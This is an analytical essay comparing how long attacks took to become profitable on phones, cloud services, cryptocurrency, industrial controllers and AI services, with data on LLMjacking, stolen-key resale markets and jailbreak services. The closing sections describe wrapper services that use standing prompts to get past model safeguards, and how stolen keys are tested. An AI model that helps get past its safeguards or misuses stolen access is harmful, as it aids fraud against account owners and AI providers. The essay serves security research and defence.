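By 2011, warnings about mobile malware had returned. *Mobile Malware Madness* quotes the network company Juniper for a 400 percent rise in Android malware in the first six months of the year. Zhou and Jiang also quote a 400 percent rise, but "since summer 2010", when there was hardly any. Both figures count new malicious programs. A thousand of these can have infected almost nobody, and they may be small variations on a few originals. Two families made up more than half of Zhou and Jiang's collection.

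Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) measured infections instead in *The Core of the Matter*, using traffic from a large American mobile carrier on 21 days between April and June 2012. When an app contacts a server, the phone first looks up the server's address by name. They checked those lookups against a list of 2,932 names with known links to phone malware, then narrowed the matches to 19 names that criminals had used directly for malicious activity. Of the 380,537,128 mobile devices in the data, 3,492, or about 0.0009 percent, had looked up one of those 19.

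On an average day, the researchers saw about 18 million devices, of which 166 contacted a listed name. They could recognise a phone within one day but not from one day to the next. The often repeated figure of "3,500 infected phones out of 380 million" is therefore misleading, because it counts a phone in use on all 21 days 21 times.

The true share of infected phones could therefore be higher than 0.0009 percent. But the study included at least 18 million different phones, and at most 3,492 of them made contact during it, which is no more than about one in 5,000, or 0.02 percent.

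That limit covers only malware on the list. A trojan that sent texts and never went online would have gone undetected. The carrier was American, while many of the texting trojans targeted Russia and China. More than half of the 3,492 contacts came from one program, FakeDoc, which stole account details and which some security firms treated as unwanted advertising software. Researchers had exposed it six months earlier, but phones were still contacting its server.

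The result also depends on what counts as a sign of infection. In the same data, about 8 percent of devices contacted a server with a bad reputation, and iPhones did so as often as other phones. That is nearly ten thousand times the rate for known phone malware, though a phone can contact such a server without being infected. Other estimates from the period fall in between. A broader analysis of carrier traffic found malware on about 0.4 percent of Android phones, and one security firm's count implied more than 4 percent.

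Even the middle estimates were far below what the headlines suggested. Lever and colleagues attributed this to the app stores, the phones' security design and the small profit an infected phone offered. CircleID's *Is there really a mobile malware pandemic* (2013) also criticized headlines that count malware samples. It is not independent confirmation, because it draws on data from the security firm Damballa, which employed one of the researchers.

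Forecasts of a great wave of attacks on phones continued anyway. Alcatel-Lucent wrote in *Mobile malware* (2015) that phones were "becoming the target of choice for cybercriminals". The company supplied carriers with malware detection, and a count of infected phones can't show that criminals prefer phones to other targets.

### Bank accounts, contactless cards and spies

Phones became more profitable to attack once banks made them part of their security. Criminals already knew how to empty online bank accounts, but many banks had begun texting customers a code to approve each payment. The trojans Zitmo and Spitmo, which appeared on Android in 2011, stole those codes. They worked with a virus on the victim's PC. When the victim logged in to the bank, the virus prompted them to install a phone app that supposedly added protection, and the app forwarded the codes to the thieves.

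Later trojans no longer need the PC. They typically wait until the victim opens a banking app, cover it with a copy of its login screen, and operate the phone remotely. Developers rent them to other criminals by the month, so this attack class has passed the "traded" stage. Kaspersky's count of banking-trojan attacks on its customers' Android phones roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The count measures attacks rather than stolen money.

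In 2011, Felt and colleagues predicted that malware would target the short-range radio that phones use for contactless payment, because it makes moving money easy. They cited a projection that such payments would reach $670 billion by 2015. In August 2024, the security firm ESET described the first Android malware to relay a contactless bank card's signal to a thief's phone, and by 2025 criminals were renting out similar tools. The prediction was right about the target and the reason, but the attack appeared about 13 years later.

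States attacked phones earlier than most criminals did and followed none of these timings. In 2009 an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates sent 145,000 BlackBerry owners spyware disguised as an update, which copied their emails to a government server. Felt and colleagues expected governments to keep working through carriers and manufacturers in this way. Governments also bought spyware from private companies. In 2016 researchers found that Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, could use three previously unknown flaws to take over an iPhone after its user tapped a link. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that another company's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists.

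App stores and quick updates do much less to stop this kind of attacker, because a government will pay for new flaws that mass-market criminals could not afford. Government attacks also have too few victims to detect with a broad survey. Ninety people among WhatsApp's more than two billion users would not have shown up in a study like the one of the American carrier.

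## Date the attacks on cloud services, cryptocurrency and industrial control systems

Card thieves on the early web had trouble selling what they stole, while phone trojans could bill their victims almost at once. Cloud services, cryptocurrency and industrial control systems differ even more in how easily an attacker can make money from them. Cryptocurrency is already money, but a hijacked cloud server is worth something only to an attacker who can use or resell it. An industrial controller, such as one that opens a valve in a chemical plant, holds nothing a thief could sell.

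### Spying between cloud customers

Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in August 2006, through its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). Each customer gets a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but may share hardware with other customers' virtual machines. Sharing hardware with strangers was obviously new, and researchers soon asked whether one customer could spy on another.

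Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, tried the attack on Amazon's EC2. They first had to get a virtual machine onto the same hardware as the target's. They rented 20 machines for each combination of location and machine type and found that Amazon assigned internal addresses in regular blocks, so a target's address showed roughly where it was and what type of machine it ran on. They could then rent machines of the same type in the same place and check whether any shared the target's hardware. In some scenarios, spending a few dollars gave them a 40 percent chance of getting a machine there.

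They then had to get information from the neighbouring machine by measuring its use of shared parts such as the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory. In preliminary results, they could measure bursts of activity, which might reveal when somebody was typing, but they did not recover a password or an encryption key.

In 2012 a group that included Ristenpart went further and extracted an encryption key from a neighbouring virtual machine in a laboratory, and in 2015 another group did it on EC2. In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that could let one program read another's memory, and cloud companies hurried to protect their machines. No one has publicly confirmed a theft from a cloud customer by these methods, though a spy agency might have carried one out unnoticed.

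The method suited criminals poorly because they would have to pay for placement again with each victim and interpret noisy measurements, and they might still have nothing to sell. Ristenpart and colleagues had deliberately left out break-ins through flaws in the customer's own software, because people already understood that threat. Anyone forecasting attacks from the research literature would therefore have expected the wrong one.

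### Stolen keys and hijacked computing

Criminals mostly got into cloud accounts by using customers' keys. In January 2014 the security analyst Rich Mogull described how he had accidentally published his Amazon key on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Strangers found it and ran up a bill of about $500 by renting large machines in his name. They used the machines to mine Litecoin, a cryptocurrency that pays new coins to people whose computers do certain calculations. Other customers had reported similar bills, so the attack had reached the "repeated for gain" stage by January 2014, at most seven and a half years after EC2 opened.

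Mining gave attackers a way to make money from stolen computing power. Electricity and hardware normally use up most of a miner's earnings, but a thief leaves those costs to the victim. The security firm Sysdig estimated in 2022 that victims were billed about $53 for every dollar's worth of coins that attackers mined. The timing of the attack on Mogull's account also fits this motive, since Litecoin's price had risen about tenfold in November 2013, only weeks earlier.

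In February 2018 the security firm RedLock reported that attackers had got into Tesla's cloud account through an administration console with no password. They found Amazon keys there and used Tesla's machines to mine cryptocurrency. They avoided notice by keeping processor load low and hiding the address of their mining server. The same account gave access to Tesla's stored vehicle data, but the attackers apparently preferred the computing power.

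In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data on about 106 million Capital One credit card applicants. She exploited a badly configured firewall to get its temporary keys from Amazon's internal information service, then used them to read the bank's storage. According to prosecutors, she had written a program to look for the same mistake in other accounts, copied data from more than 30 organisations, and installed cryptocurrency mining software on some victims' machines. A jury convicted her in 2022. Nobody showed that she had sold the data, so mining was the only part of the scheme known to produce income.

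In 2024 criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. Google's Mandiant said about 165 organisations might be affected. The attackers logged in with customers' passwords rather than breaking into Snowflake itself. Malware had collected the passwords from infected computers, in some cases as early as 2020, and the accounts didn't require a second proof of identity. American prosecutors say the group extorted at least 36 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million, from three victims.

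Attackers had an even easier way into storage left open to anyone on the internet. In January 2017, criminals wiped more than 20,000 unprotected MongoDB databases, many of them on rented servers, and left notes demanding bitcoin for the data's return. The same year, a researcher found records on 198 million American voters in unprotected Amazon storage, but that exposure doesn't count as an attack because nobody is known to have misused the records.

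Google reported in November 2021 that attackers had used 86 percent of 50 recently compromised customer machines to mine cryptocurrency, which is good evidence that hijacking computing power was routine by then. Its later *Threat Horizons* reports attribute 47 percent of break-ins in the first half of 2025 to weak or missing credentials and 29 percent to configuration mistakes. In the second half, about 45 percent came from flaws in software that customers ran themselves, and 27 percent from weak or missing credentials. These figures cover only the cases one provider saw, and the order changed within six months. Still, criminals were exploiting all of these weaknesses long before the cloud existed.

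### The first bitcoin thefts

Bitcoin went into use in January 2009, but for more than a year the coins were worth almost nothing. In August 2010 somebody used a flaw in the software to create 184 billion bitcoins, although the system was supposed to allow only 21 million. Developers fixed the flaw and erased the coins within hours. A bitcoin first reached one US dollar in February 2011. That June a user reported that a thief had taken 25,000 coins, then worth about half a million dollars, from his computer, and days later attackers broke into Mt. Gox, the largest exchange.

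So thieves were making money about two and a half years after the release, but only four months after a coin was worth a dollar. They didn't have to find a buyer for what they stole. They needed no new skills, because a bitcoin wallet was a file on a computer and criminals already knew how to steal files.

Exchanges, where people swap bitcoins for ordinary money, became the best targets because they held many customers' coins in one place. An early study, *Beware the Middleman* (Moore and Christin, 2013), examined 40 exchanges that had opened over the previous three years. By January 2013, 18 had closed. Nine of the 40 had suffered a breach, and five of those later closed. Another 13 closed without announcing a breach. Moore and Christin could find out what happened to customers' money at 11 of the closed exchanges, of which five had not repaid customers and six claimed they had.

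They also estimated how the probability of a breach, p, depended on an exchange's average daily volume of trade in bitcoins and on how long it had been open:

ln [p / (1 − p)] = −4.304 + 0.514 × log₂(daily volume) − 0.104 × (months open)

Each doubling of daily volume multiplies the odds of a breach by about 1.67. For an exchange open for a year, the formula gives a 20 percent chance at 275 bitcoins a day and a 70 percent chance at 5,570.

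This is a better test of the claim about new technology than most, because every exchange in the sample was new. Novelty can't explain why thieves broke into some exchanges and not others, but the amount of money passing through them partly can. Each doubling of that amount also cut the risk of closure by 16 percent, so growth helped an exchange survive but also attracted thieves.

The sample has only nine breaches, though, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.67 estimate runs from 1.18 to 2.85. Customers were also more likely to hear about a theft if the exchange was large, and some of the 13 exchanges that closed quietly may have hidden one. In the formula, the odds of a breach fall by about 10 percent for each month an exchange had been open, but that estimate was not statistically significant. It might mean that the newest exchanges were the weakest, but the cause could also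 run the other way, because a breach that closes an exchange stops it from getting older.

By March 2015, 26 of 80 exchanges had been breached at least once, which is enough to call these thefts routine. Bitcoin services also faced denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic so that its customers can't reach it. *Empirical Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, by Vasek, Thornton and Moore, found 142 such attacks on 40 services in forum posts from May 2011 to October 2013. These attacks steal nothing by themselves, but they can help a rival or an extortionist.

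### The DAO and decentralised finance

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain that opened in July 2015. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. When an investor withdrew money, the contract sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. A payment on Ethereum can trigger a program belonging to the recipient, and the attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal, which the contract paid because the balance had not yet changed. A developer had publicly described this kind of flaw about a week before 17 June 2016, when the attacker withdrew about 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million. The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from moving the money for several weeks, and in that time most of Ethereum's users agreed on a change to the blockchain that returned it. A minority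 refused and continued using the old version, where the attacker kept coins worth much less.

Developers later used smart contracts to build exchanges and lending services, known as decentralised finance, or DeFi. *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) collected 181 incidents, including accidents as well as attacks, on two blockchains between April 2018 and April 2022. Losses totalled at least $3.24 billion, or about $18 million per incident. The money held in DeFi services peaked at $253 billion in December 2021. The four years of losses came to about 1.3 percent of that peak, but a larger share of the average amount held, because the services held far less in the earlier years.

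Price oracle attacks were the most common type of incident, at 15 percent. An oracle is the source a smart contract uses to look up a price. Suppose an attacker owns a million tokens that trade at $1, and a lending service takes its price from a small exchange. The attacker buys tokens there until the price reaches $5. The lending service now values the million tokens at $5 million and lends $4 million against them. The attacker keeps the loan and abandons the tokens, gaining up to $3 million, less the cost of moving the price.

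Moving a price used to take a lot of capital. Flash loans now let anyone borrow a very large sum without collateral, as long as they repay it within the same transaction. If they can't, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. An attack therefore costs almost nothing for someone who can write the program.

Zhou and colleagues also reviewed 77 academic papers and found that few dealt with price oracle attacks or with the second most frequent type of incident. Researchers had studied coding mistakes inside single contracts more thoroughly than how one service could be harmed through another. As with the cloud, the research did not predict well where the losses would come from. Defenders had some time to step in during 103 of the attacks, which took more than one transaction, but they did not make full use of it.

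### Yearly thefts and North Korea's share

Most published totals for cryptocurrency theft come from Chainalysis, a firm that traces payments on blockchains. The table's totals come from OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* (2023) for 2021, finews.asia for 2022 to 2024 and The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* for 2025. The total for 2026 is calculated from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, which puts North Korea's thefts by the end of October at $7.4 billion, or 85 percent of the total.

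| Year | Stolen | North Korea's share | Largest theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $3.3 billion | 12 to 15 percent | Poly Network, $610 million, later returned |
| 2022 | $3.7 billion | About 45 percent | Ronin, about $620 million |
| 2023 | $1.8 billion | About 37 percent | Mixin, about $200 million |
| 2024 | $2.2 billion | 61 percent | DMM Bitcoin, $305 million |
| 2025 | $3.4 billion | 59 percent | Bybit, $1.5 billion |
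| 2026, to 30 October | About $8.7 billion | 85 percent | Binance, $6.4 billion |

These figures change as investigators trace more thefts. Chainalysis first put the total for 2022 at $3.8 billion. OCCRP's headline attributed most of it to North Korea, but the estimate at the time was $1.7 billion, less than half. The totals also depend partly on coin prices, though they reached a record in 2022 while the market was falling.

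The rise in North Korea's share comes from a few very large thefts. In 2024 its hackers were behind 47 of 303 incidents, or 16 percent, but took $1.34 billion of the $2.2 billion stolen (Help Net Security, *Cryptocurrency hackers stole $2.2 billion from platforms in 2024*). Three thefts made up more than two thirds of the 2025 total (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). Without the Binance theft, North Korea's share of the 2026 total would be a little under half. Next year's total will therefore depend mostly on whether one or two big thefts succeed.

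Over 82 percent of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2022 came from DeFi services, but by the middle of 2024 thieves were turning to centralised services such as exchanges. North Korean hackers typically steal the private keys that control an exchange's coins, often by deceiving staff, and some take jobs at cryptocurrency companies under false identities. They use these old methods against the largest stores of money. Hackers also still profit from new kinds of flaw. Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026) describes how hackers used a software bug to exchange worthless tokens for $320 million in bitcoin.

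The Binance theft shows how much the cash-out route matters even when attackers steal money. Coins began to leave the exchange's wallets at about 4:20 pm Eastern time on 29 October 2026, according to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). The attackers used valid signed authorisations, so they had somehow gained the ability to approve payments. Binance was investigating an engineer's compromised laptop, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, which it also blames for the Bybit theft, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026).

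Billions of the stolen dollars were in stablecoins, which keep a fixed value and can be frozen by the companies that issue them. The attackers hurried to swap these for ether, which nobody can freeze. In about 20 minutes they turned $325 million in stablecoins into $285 million in ether, a loss of 12 percent, and the first freezes came by 5:14 pm. TRM Labs counts nearly $2.7 billion frozen, about two fifths of the theft, and $2.4 billion still held by the attackers in coins with no issuer. More was frozen than the attackers kept, but the theft was still very profitable.

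### Old controllers and state attackers

Programmable logic controllers are small, rugged computers that switch pumps, valves and circuit breakers. They date from about 1969, and many plants still run decades-old equipment whose designers assumed that only the plant's staff could reach it. Modbus, a common language for sending commands to controllers, appeared in 1979 and cannot check who sent a command.

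If weak security were enough to attract attackers, these systems would have suffered early and often. The best-known cases are few and late.

| Target | Date | Effect | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage works in Maroochy, Australia | 2000 | Spilled about 800,000 litres of sewage | A contractor whom the council had refused a job |
| Iranian uranium plant (Stuxnet) | By 2009, discovered in 2010 | Damaged about 1,000 centrifuges | The United States and Israel, according to press reports |
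| Ukrainian power companies | December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for hours | Russian military intelligence, according to a US indictment |
| Ukrainian transmission station | December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | The same |
| Saudi petrochemical plant (Triton) | 2017 | Safety controllers shut the plant down | A Russian state institute, according to the US Treasury |
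| Heating in Lviv, Ukraine (FrostyGoop) | January 2024 | Over 600 apartment buildings lost heating for about two days | No official finding |
| Norwegian dam | April 2025 | A valve stood open for four hours | Pro-Russian hackers, according to Norway's security service |
| Polish energy sites | December 2025 | About 30 wind and solar sites lost contact with the grid operator, with no blackout | Russian state hackers, according to Polish officials |
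| American water and energy sites | Spring 2026 | Disrupted internet-connected controllers | Iran-linked hackers, according to US agencies |

Stuxnet shows why such attacks used to be beyond most criminals. It spread through four previously unknown flaws in Windows, which were expensive on their own. Its makers also had to know exactly how the Iranian plant had set up its centrifuges. The program changed the centrifuges' speed and played back normal readings so that the operators noticed nothing. Very little of that work could be reused against another plant. In the Triton case, the attackers reached the safety controllers, which shut a plant down before something explodes, and triggered a shutdown, apparently by mistake.

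Attacks have since become easier. The security firm Dragos, which described FrostyGoop in July 2024, found that the malware sent ordinary Modbus commands and that about 46,000 devices using Modbus were reachable from the internet. The people who opened the Norwegian valve apparently only had to guess a weak password. This has let in less capable attackers, but so far they have mostly been hacktivists who want attention or want to frighten people, with few criminals among them.

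As is usual with attacks by states, the dates in the table are the latest possible start dates. Symantec found that an early version of Stuxnet was already in circulation in 2007, three years before anyone discovered the attack.

### Why extortionists choose the office network

Opening a circuit breaker can cut power to a city, but it doesn't make the attacker any money. Sabotaging industrial equipment suits a state that is at war or wants to delay another country's nuclear programme. To profit from it, a criminal would have to extort the owner by threatening damage.

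Extorting a plant by threatening its control systems is hard. Every plant has its own mixture of equipment, so criminals have to learn each one separately, and the attack doesn't scale. The victim also has to believe the threat, and staff can often take over manually. In Ukraine in 2015, engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers themselves. Endangering lives also attracts much more attention from police and governments than ordinary extortion does.

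Attackers can get the same ransom with less work by going after the company's office network. It runs on Windows, like other companies' networks, so a gang can use the ransomware it already has, and a company that can't take orders or send bills may have to stop production anyway. In May 2021 the gang DarkSide used one stolen password to get into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast, and locked computers there. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution and paid about $4.4 million, though the gang had apparently never touched the controllers. Dragos counted 1,693 ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in 2024, and nearly all of those it describes were on ordinary computers.

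The outcry over the Colonial Pipeline attack also shows that going too far can hurt the attackers. American investigators recovered most of the bitcoin paid as ransom, and DarkSide announced within days of the attack that it was closing.

### Five platforms compared

The table compares these three histories with those of the web and smartphones. The lower half rates the five factors from the attacker's point of view during roughly the first five years after release. For control systems, which attackers could not reach for decades, the ratings are for around 2010.

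| | Web | Smartphones | Cloud services | Cryptocurrency | Industrial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1993 | 2000 for Symbian, 2008 for Android | 2006 | 2009 | About 1969 |
| First demonstration | By 1995 | 2004 | 2009 | 2010 | 2000 |
| First use for gain | By 1996 for attention, by 2001 for money | By 2010 on Android | By January 2014 | June 2011 | By 2010 for disruption, no clear case for money |
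| Routine stage | By 2008 | By 2012, on few phones | By 2021 | By 2015 | Not reached |
| Main attackers | Vandals, then criminals | Criminals, and states as spies | Criminals | Criminals, then North Korea | States |
| Payoff | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor for criminals, good for states |
| Cash-out route | Poor | Good, through the phone bill | Poor until coin mining | Good, since the loot is money | None |
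| Density of viable targets | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good, since exchanges pool coins | Poor |
| Cost to build | Good | Good | Good with stolen keys | Good | Poor |
| Older methods | Fraud elsewhere paid better | Premium-rate fraud carried over | Password theft carried over | Ordinary break-ins carried over | Office ransomware wins the same ransom |

Novelty alone predicts fairly well when someone will first demonstrate an attack, which happened within about four years of release in four of the five cases. It is a much weaker predictor of when criminals start to make money. That took about two years on Android, two and a half for cryptocurrency, up to seven and a half for cloud services and up to eight on the web. There is still no clear case of criminals making money from attacks on industrial controllers after more than half a century. The order roughly follows how easily an attacker could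 turn a successful attack into money.

The gaps between launch and attack are shorter when measured from when the last condition attackers needed was in place. Thieves began stealing bitcoin within about four months of its price reaching a dollar, and attackers were using hijacked cloud accounts to mine Litecoin within weeks of its price rise. Criminals already had a way to get paid for attacks on Android, so they were waiting only for enough phones. This suggests watching for the missing condition instead of counting years from a launch, although that condition is always easier to identify afterwards.

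Once there was money to steal, a technology's newness does seem to have led to earlier attacks. The DAO lost its ether three weeks after it finished raising money, partly because nobody had much experience writing smart contracts. But attackers often used old techniques, such as stolen passwords to get into new cloud accounts and ordinary break-ins at new cryptocurrency exchanges.

Five hand-picked cases can't prove much. They are all famous, and technologies that criminals ignored are mostly missing because people rarely write about attacks that didn't happen. The cases also aren't independent, since cryptocurrency made it profitable to hijack cloud machines. The lags depend on the chosen start dates too. For smartphones, the lag is up to ten years instead of two if counted from the first Symbian phones.

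The ratings are even weaker, because whoever fills them in already knows what happened. The two platforms rated as having a good cash-out route are exactly the two where criminals profited soonest. There are ten ways to choose two platforms from five, so a factor that rated two of them "good" at random would match one time in ten. With five such factors, the chance that at least one would match by luck is about 41 percent.

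Comparisons within one type of platform are better evidence that payment matters to attackers. Trojans that send text messages appeared on phones that let apps text without the user's permission, but not on the iPhone. Among 40 equally new cryptocurrency exchanges, thieves favoured the busier ones. These comparisons support rating a new class of attack on its payoff and how easily attackers can cash out before its novelty. They don't show how many years after a technology's launch the attacks will begin.

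## Rate the theft of AI access and attacks on AI software

Access theft, attacks on AI software, and malicious packages and add-ons are old types of crime now aimed at AI. They have the longest record of real attacks on AI, and most of that record concerns stolen keys.

### From a stolen key to a resold model

The security firm Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking, from LLM (large language model) and hijacking. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who got into a web server through a flaw in Laravel, a common framework for building websites, that had been public since 2021. They copied cloud keys from the server and had a script that tested such keys on ten AI services. The script sent a request with an impossible length limit instead of a real question, and the type of error that came back showed whether the key could run the model. The intruders also checked whether the account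 kept records of what its users asked.

The attackers connected through a reverse proxy, a relay that uses a pool of keys to pass customers' requests to AI services without revealing the keys. Brucato took this as a sign that they meant to sell access.

People were stealing AI access before the practice was called "LLMjacking". In June 2023, Vice reported that people were collecting OpenAI keys that developers had accidentally published and sharing free use of GPT-4 on the chat service Discord. Searching for "LLMjacking" would therefore date the attack about a year late, just as searching for "cross-site scripting" would date that attack too late.

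By 2026, thieves of AI access had divided up the work. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), based on several break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated that year, describes one set of criminals that gets into companies' accounts and another that runs "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access and resell it. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. Another group ran a fake sign-up page for a club of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained a live login token, which let the thieves bypass two-factor authentication.

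In several of these cases, the thieves switched on AI services that the victim had never used, then ran up the bill, according to Sugue (2026) in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. Any company with a cloud account can therefore be a victim, even if it has no AI projects, so counting only companies that use AI would underestimate the density of viable targets.

### What victims pay and what thieves earn

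Brucato worked out the most that a thief could cost one victim per day. Amazon's cloud then let an account process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region with Anthropic's Claude 2 model, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

Four months later Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the possible cost at over $100,000 a day with newer models. Both figures are maximums calculated from price lists and quotas. Mandiant's 2026 figures are actual charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total before the victim cut off access.

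Google describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, and the login company Okta also report cases with nearly $1 million in charges. None of them names the victim, so these could be separate thefts or one theft that several firms heard about. Okta's other recent examples are smaller. An organisation that tests AI had $600,000 in credits stolen, and a software architect received a $25,000 bill.

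The thieves seem to earn far less than the victims lose. The stolen keys in Google's example supplied Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use of the leading models for about $60 a month. To take in $1 million at that price, it would need nearly 17,000 customers for a month. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) found that a rival, Poison Claude, had almost 900 active users, who at $60 each would bring in about $54,000 a month, though the two services may differ in size. Resellers also need a steady supply of new keys, because stolen ones don't last. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed and cancelled their keys.

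### Why stolen access sells

Resellers have customers because the best models are expensive and because American companies don't offer them in some countries. Sysdig found in 2024 that thieves were selling to people banned from AI services and to buyers in sanctioned countries. China is a large market. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They take payment through WeChat or Alipay and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. Some buyers want access for crime. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that stolen keys power a hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

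Discounts vary widely. Kirk found offers 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Jet Night's discount is 40 to 76 percent, since a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a package of $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or roughly $60.

A low price doesn't prove that a seller uses stolen keys. Google thinks Jet Night can only make a profit by using stolen keys, but Poison Claude used many accounts to collect the $100 bonus credits that Amazon gives new customers. Others sign up for free trials in bulk. In one month Okta logged over 105,000 attempts to sign up for an AI video service from just 251 internet addresses. Sellers can also cheat their customers by answering with a worse model than the one advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of such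 services, traces the market to high prices and regional limits, as the other sources do.

Much of the unofficial supply is repackaged free access. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn the free versions of 64 AI services into an interface other programs can use. One access route in five could choose or switch between several accounts, which spreads use over each account's free allowance. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 forbid at least one of these practices.

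They also found that 93 percent of the projects dated from 2026. Part of this apparent rapid growth may come from how they collected the projects, since a GitHub search finds only those that still exist, and developers may have deleted older ones that had stopped working.

A count of stolen access should leave out free-trial farming and resold subscriptions. These cost AI companies money and break their terms, but they don't involve breaking into anyone's account. Including them would multiply the count and mix two trends that could move in opposite directions, because an AI company can end free trials in a day but its customers will still leak keys.

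### How many keys thieves have

Infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords and logins from infected computers, supply many of the keys. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* reports counts from a free sample of such data posted on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The sample came from 5,871 computers in 162 countries.

| What Okta found | Unique items | Still valid on 2 August | Computers |
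|---|---|---|---|
| Google login tokens | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft login tokens | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic login tokens | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Cursor login tokens | 32 | 16 | 26 |
| Keys for four AI services | Not given | 24 | Not given |

Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens is true only if a Google login counts as AI-related, and Google uses the same login for mail, documents and everything else. Anthropic's tokens, which are only useful for AI, were on 7 percent of the machines. Working keys were the most valuable items and the rarest, with 24 in the sample, or about one for every 245 computers.

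Even so, supply is probably not a bottleneck. Okta calls this a small sample, which sellers gave away to attract subscribers. Other software automatically finds AI accounts in the data. Thieves also get keys from public code, shared files and cloud accounts, as Unit 42 describes, and can use a newly exposed key in a resale service within minutes.

Criminals were using stolen AI access by June 2023 and selling it by September 2024, which meets the tests for those two stages of maturity. The theft hasn't passed the test for "routine", because Mandiant's cases cover a single year and Google gives no total. The first thing to look for is a second year of figures counted the same way.

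Spies use stolen access for reasons other than resale. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group ran AI models inside cloud accounts it had broken into. Doing so used the victims' computing power and left less for outsiders to monitor. A fall in the price of AI would hurt the resellers but would not affect this group.

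### Jailbreak services

Within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were sharing prompts that got around its refusals, mostly for fun. Criminals soon began selling chatbots that supposedly refused nothing. FraudGPT appeared in mid-2023 at a few hundred dollars a month, according to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) by Rapid7, a security firm that studies criminal markets.

These dates don't show when criminals began selling jailbreaks. WormGPT, the best known of the early chatbots, reportedly ran on a freely available model with few restrictions to remove, and its creator closed it in August 2023. The security firm Trend Micro was describing "jailbreak-as-a-service" by May 2024, so jailbreaks had reached the "traded" stage by then.

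Most of today's services are what Rapid7 calls wrappers. The seller takes a commercial or open-weight model, adds a standing prompt meant to get past its safeguards, and charges for the result. Later products called WormGPT share no code with the original, and some pass requests to commercial models such as Grok. Rapid7 reports entry-level prices of a few dozen dollars and describes many of these brands as short-lived or deceptive, so the number of brands is a poor measure of the number of customers.

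Jailbreak services and stolen keys support each other. A seller who runs a wrapper on a stolen key pays nothing for the model, and when the AI company closes the account, someone else bears the loss. Rapid7 found that criminals who don't want to pay for a subscription often default to free tools and stolen accounts. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members selling keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and asking one another how to get around safeguards. Some criminals remained sceptical of AI altogether.

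There are easier ways than a jailbreak to get the same answer. A criminal who wants a convincing phishing message can get one from a model that was never trained to refuse, or ask for a polite business email. As open-weight models improve, fewer people have a reason to pay for a jailbreak. Demand for jailbreaks should last longest for tasks that only the strongest commercial models can do.

### Break-ins through AI software

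Ray is a free program that spreads AI work across many computers. Anyone who can reach its control panel over the network can make Ray run code, because the panel doesn't ask for a password. Researchers reported this as a flaw in 2023. Ray's maker, Anyscale, disagreed, saying that customers should run Ray only inside a protected network.

Many customers left their Ray installations exposed to the internet. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into them since September 2023, mining cryptocurrency on the machines and copying passwords and keys, including keys for OpenAI. In November 2025 Oligo described a new campaign that spread by itself from one installation to the next. It also counted over 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but that figure does not measure how many were broken into.

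Langflow, a tool for building AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen, shows how quickly attackers now react. A flaw in it let strangers run code without logging in. Langflow's developers fixed the flaw on 31 March 2025, and researchers published the details on 9 April. On 5 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. Some attackers used it to take over servers for denial-of-service attacks, so they weren't interested in the victim's AI.

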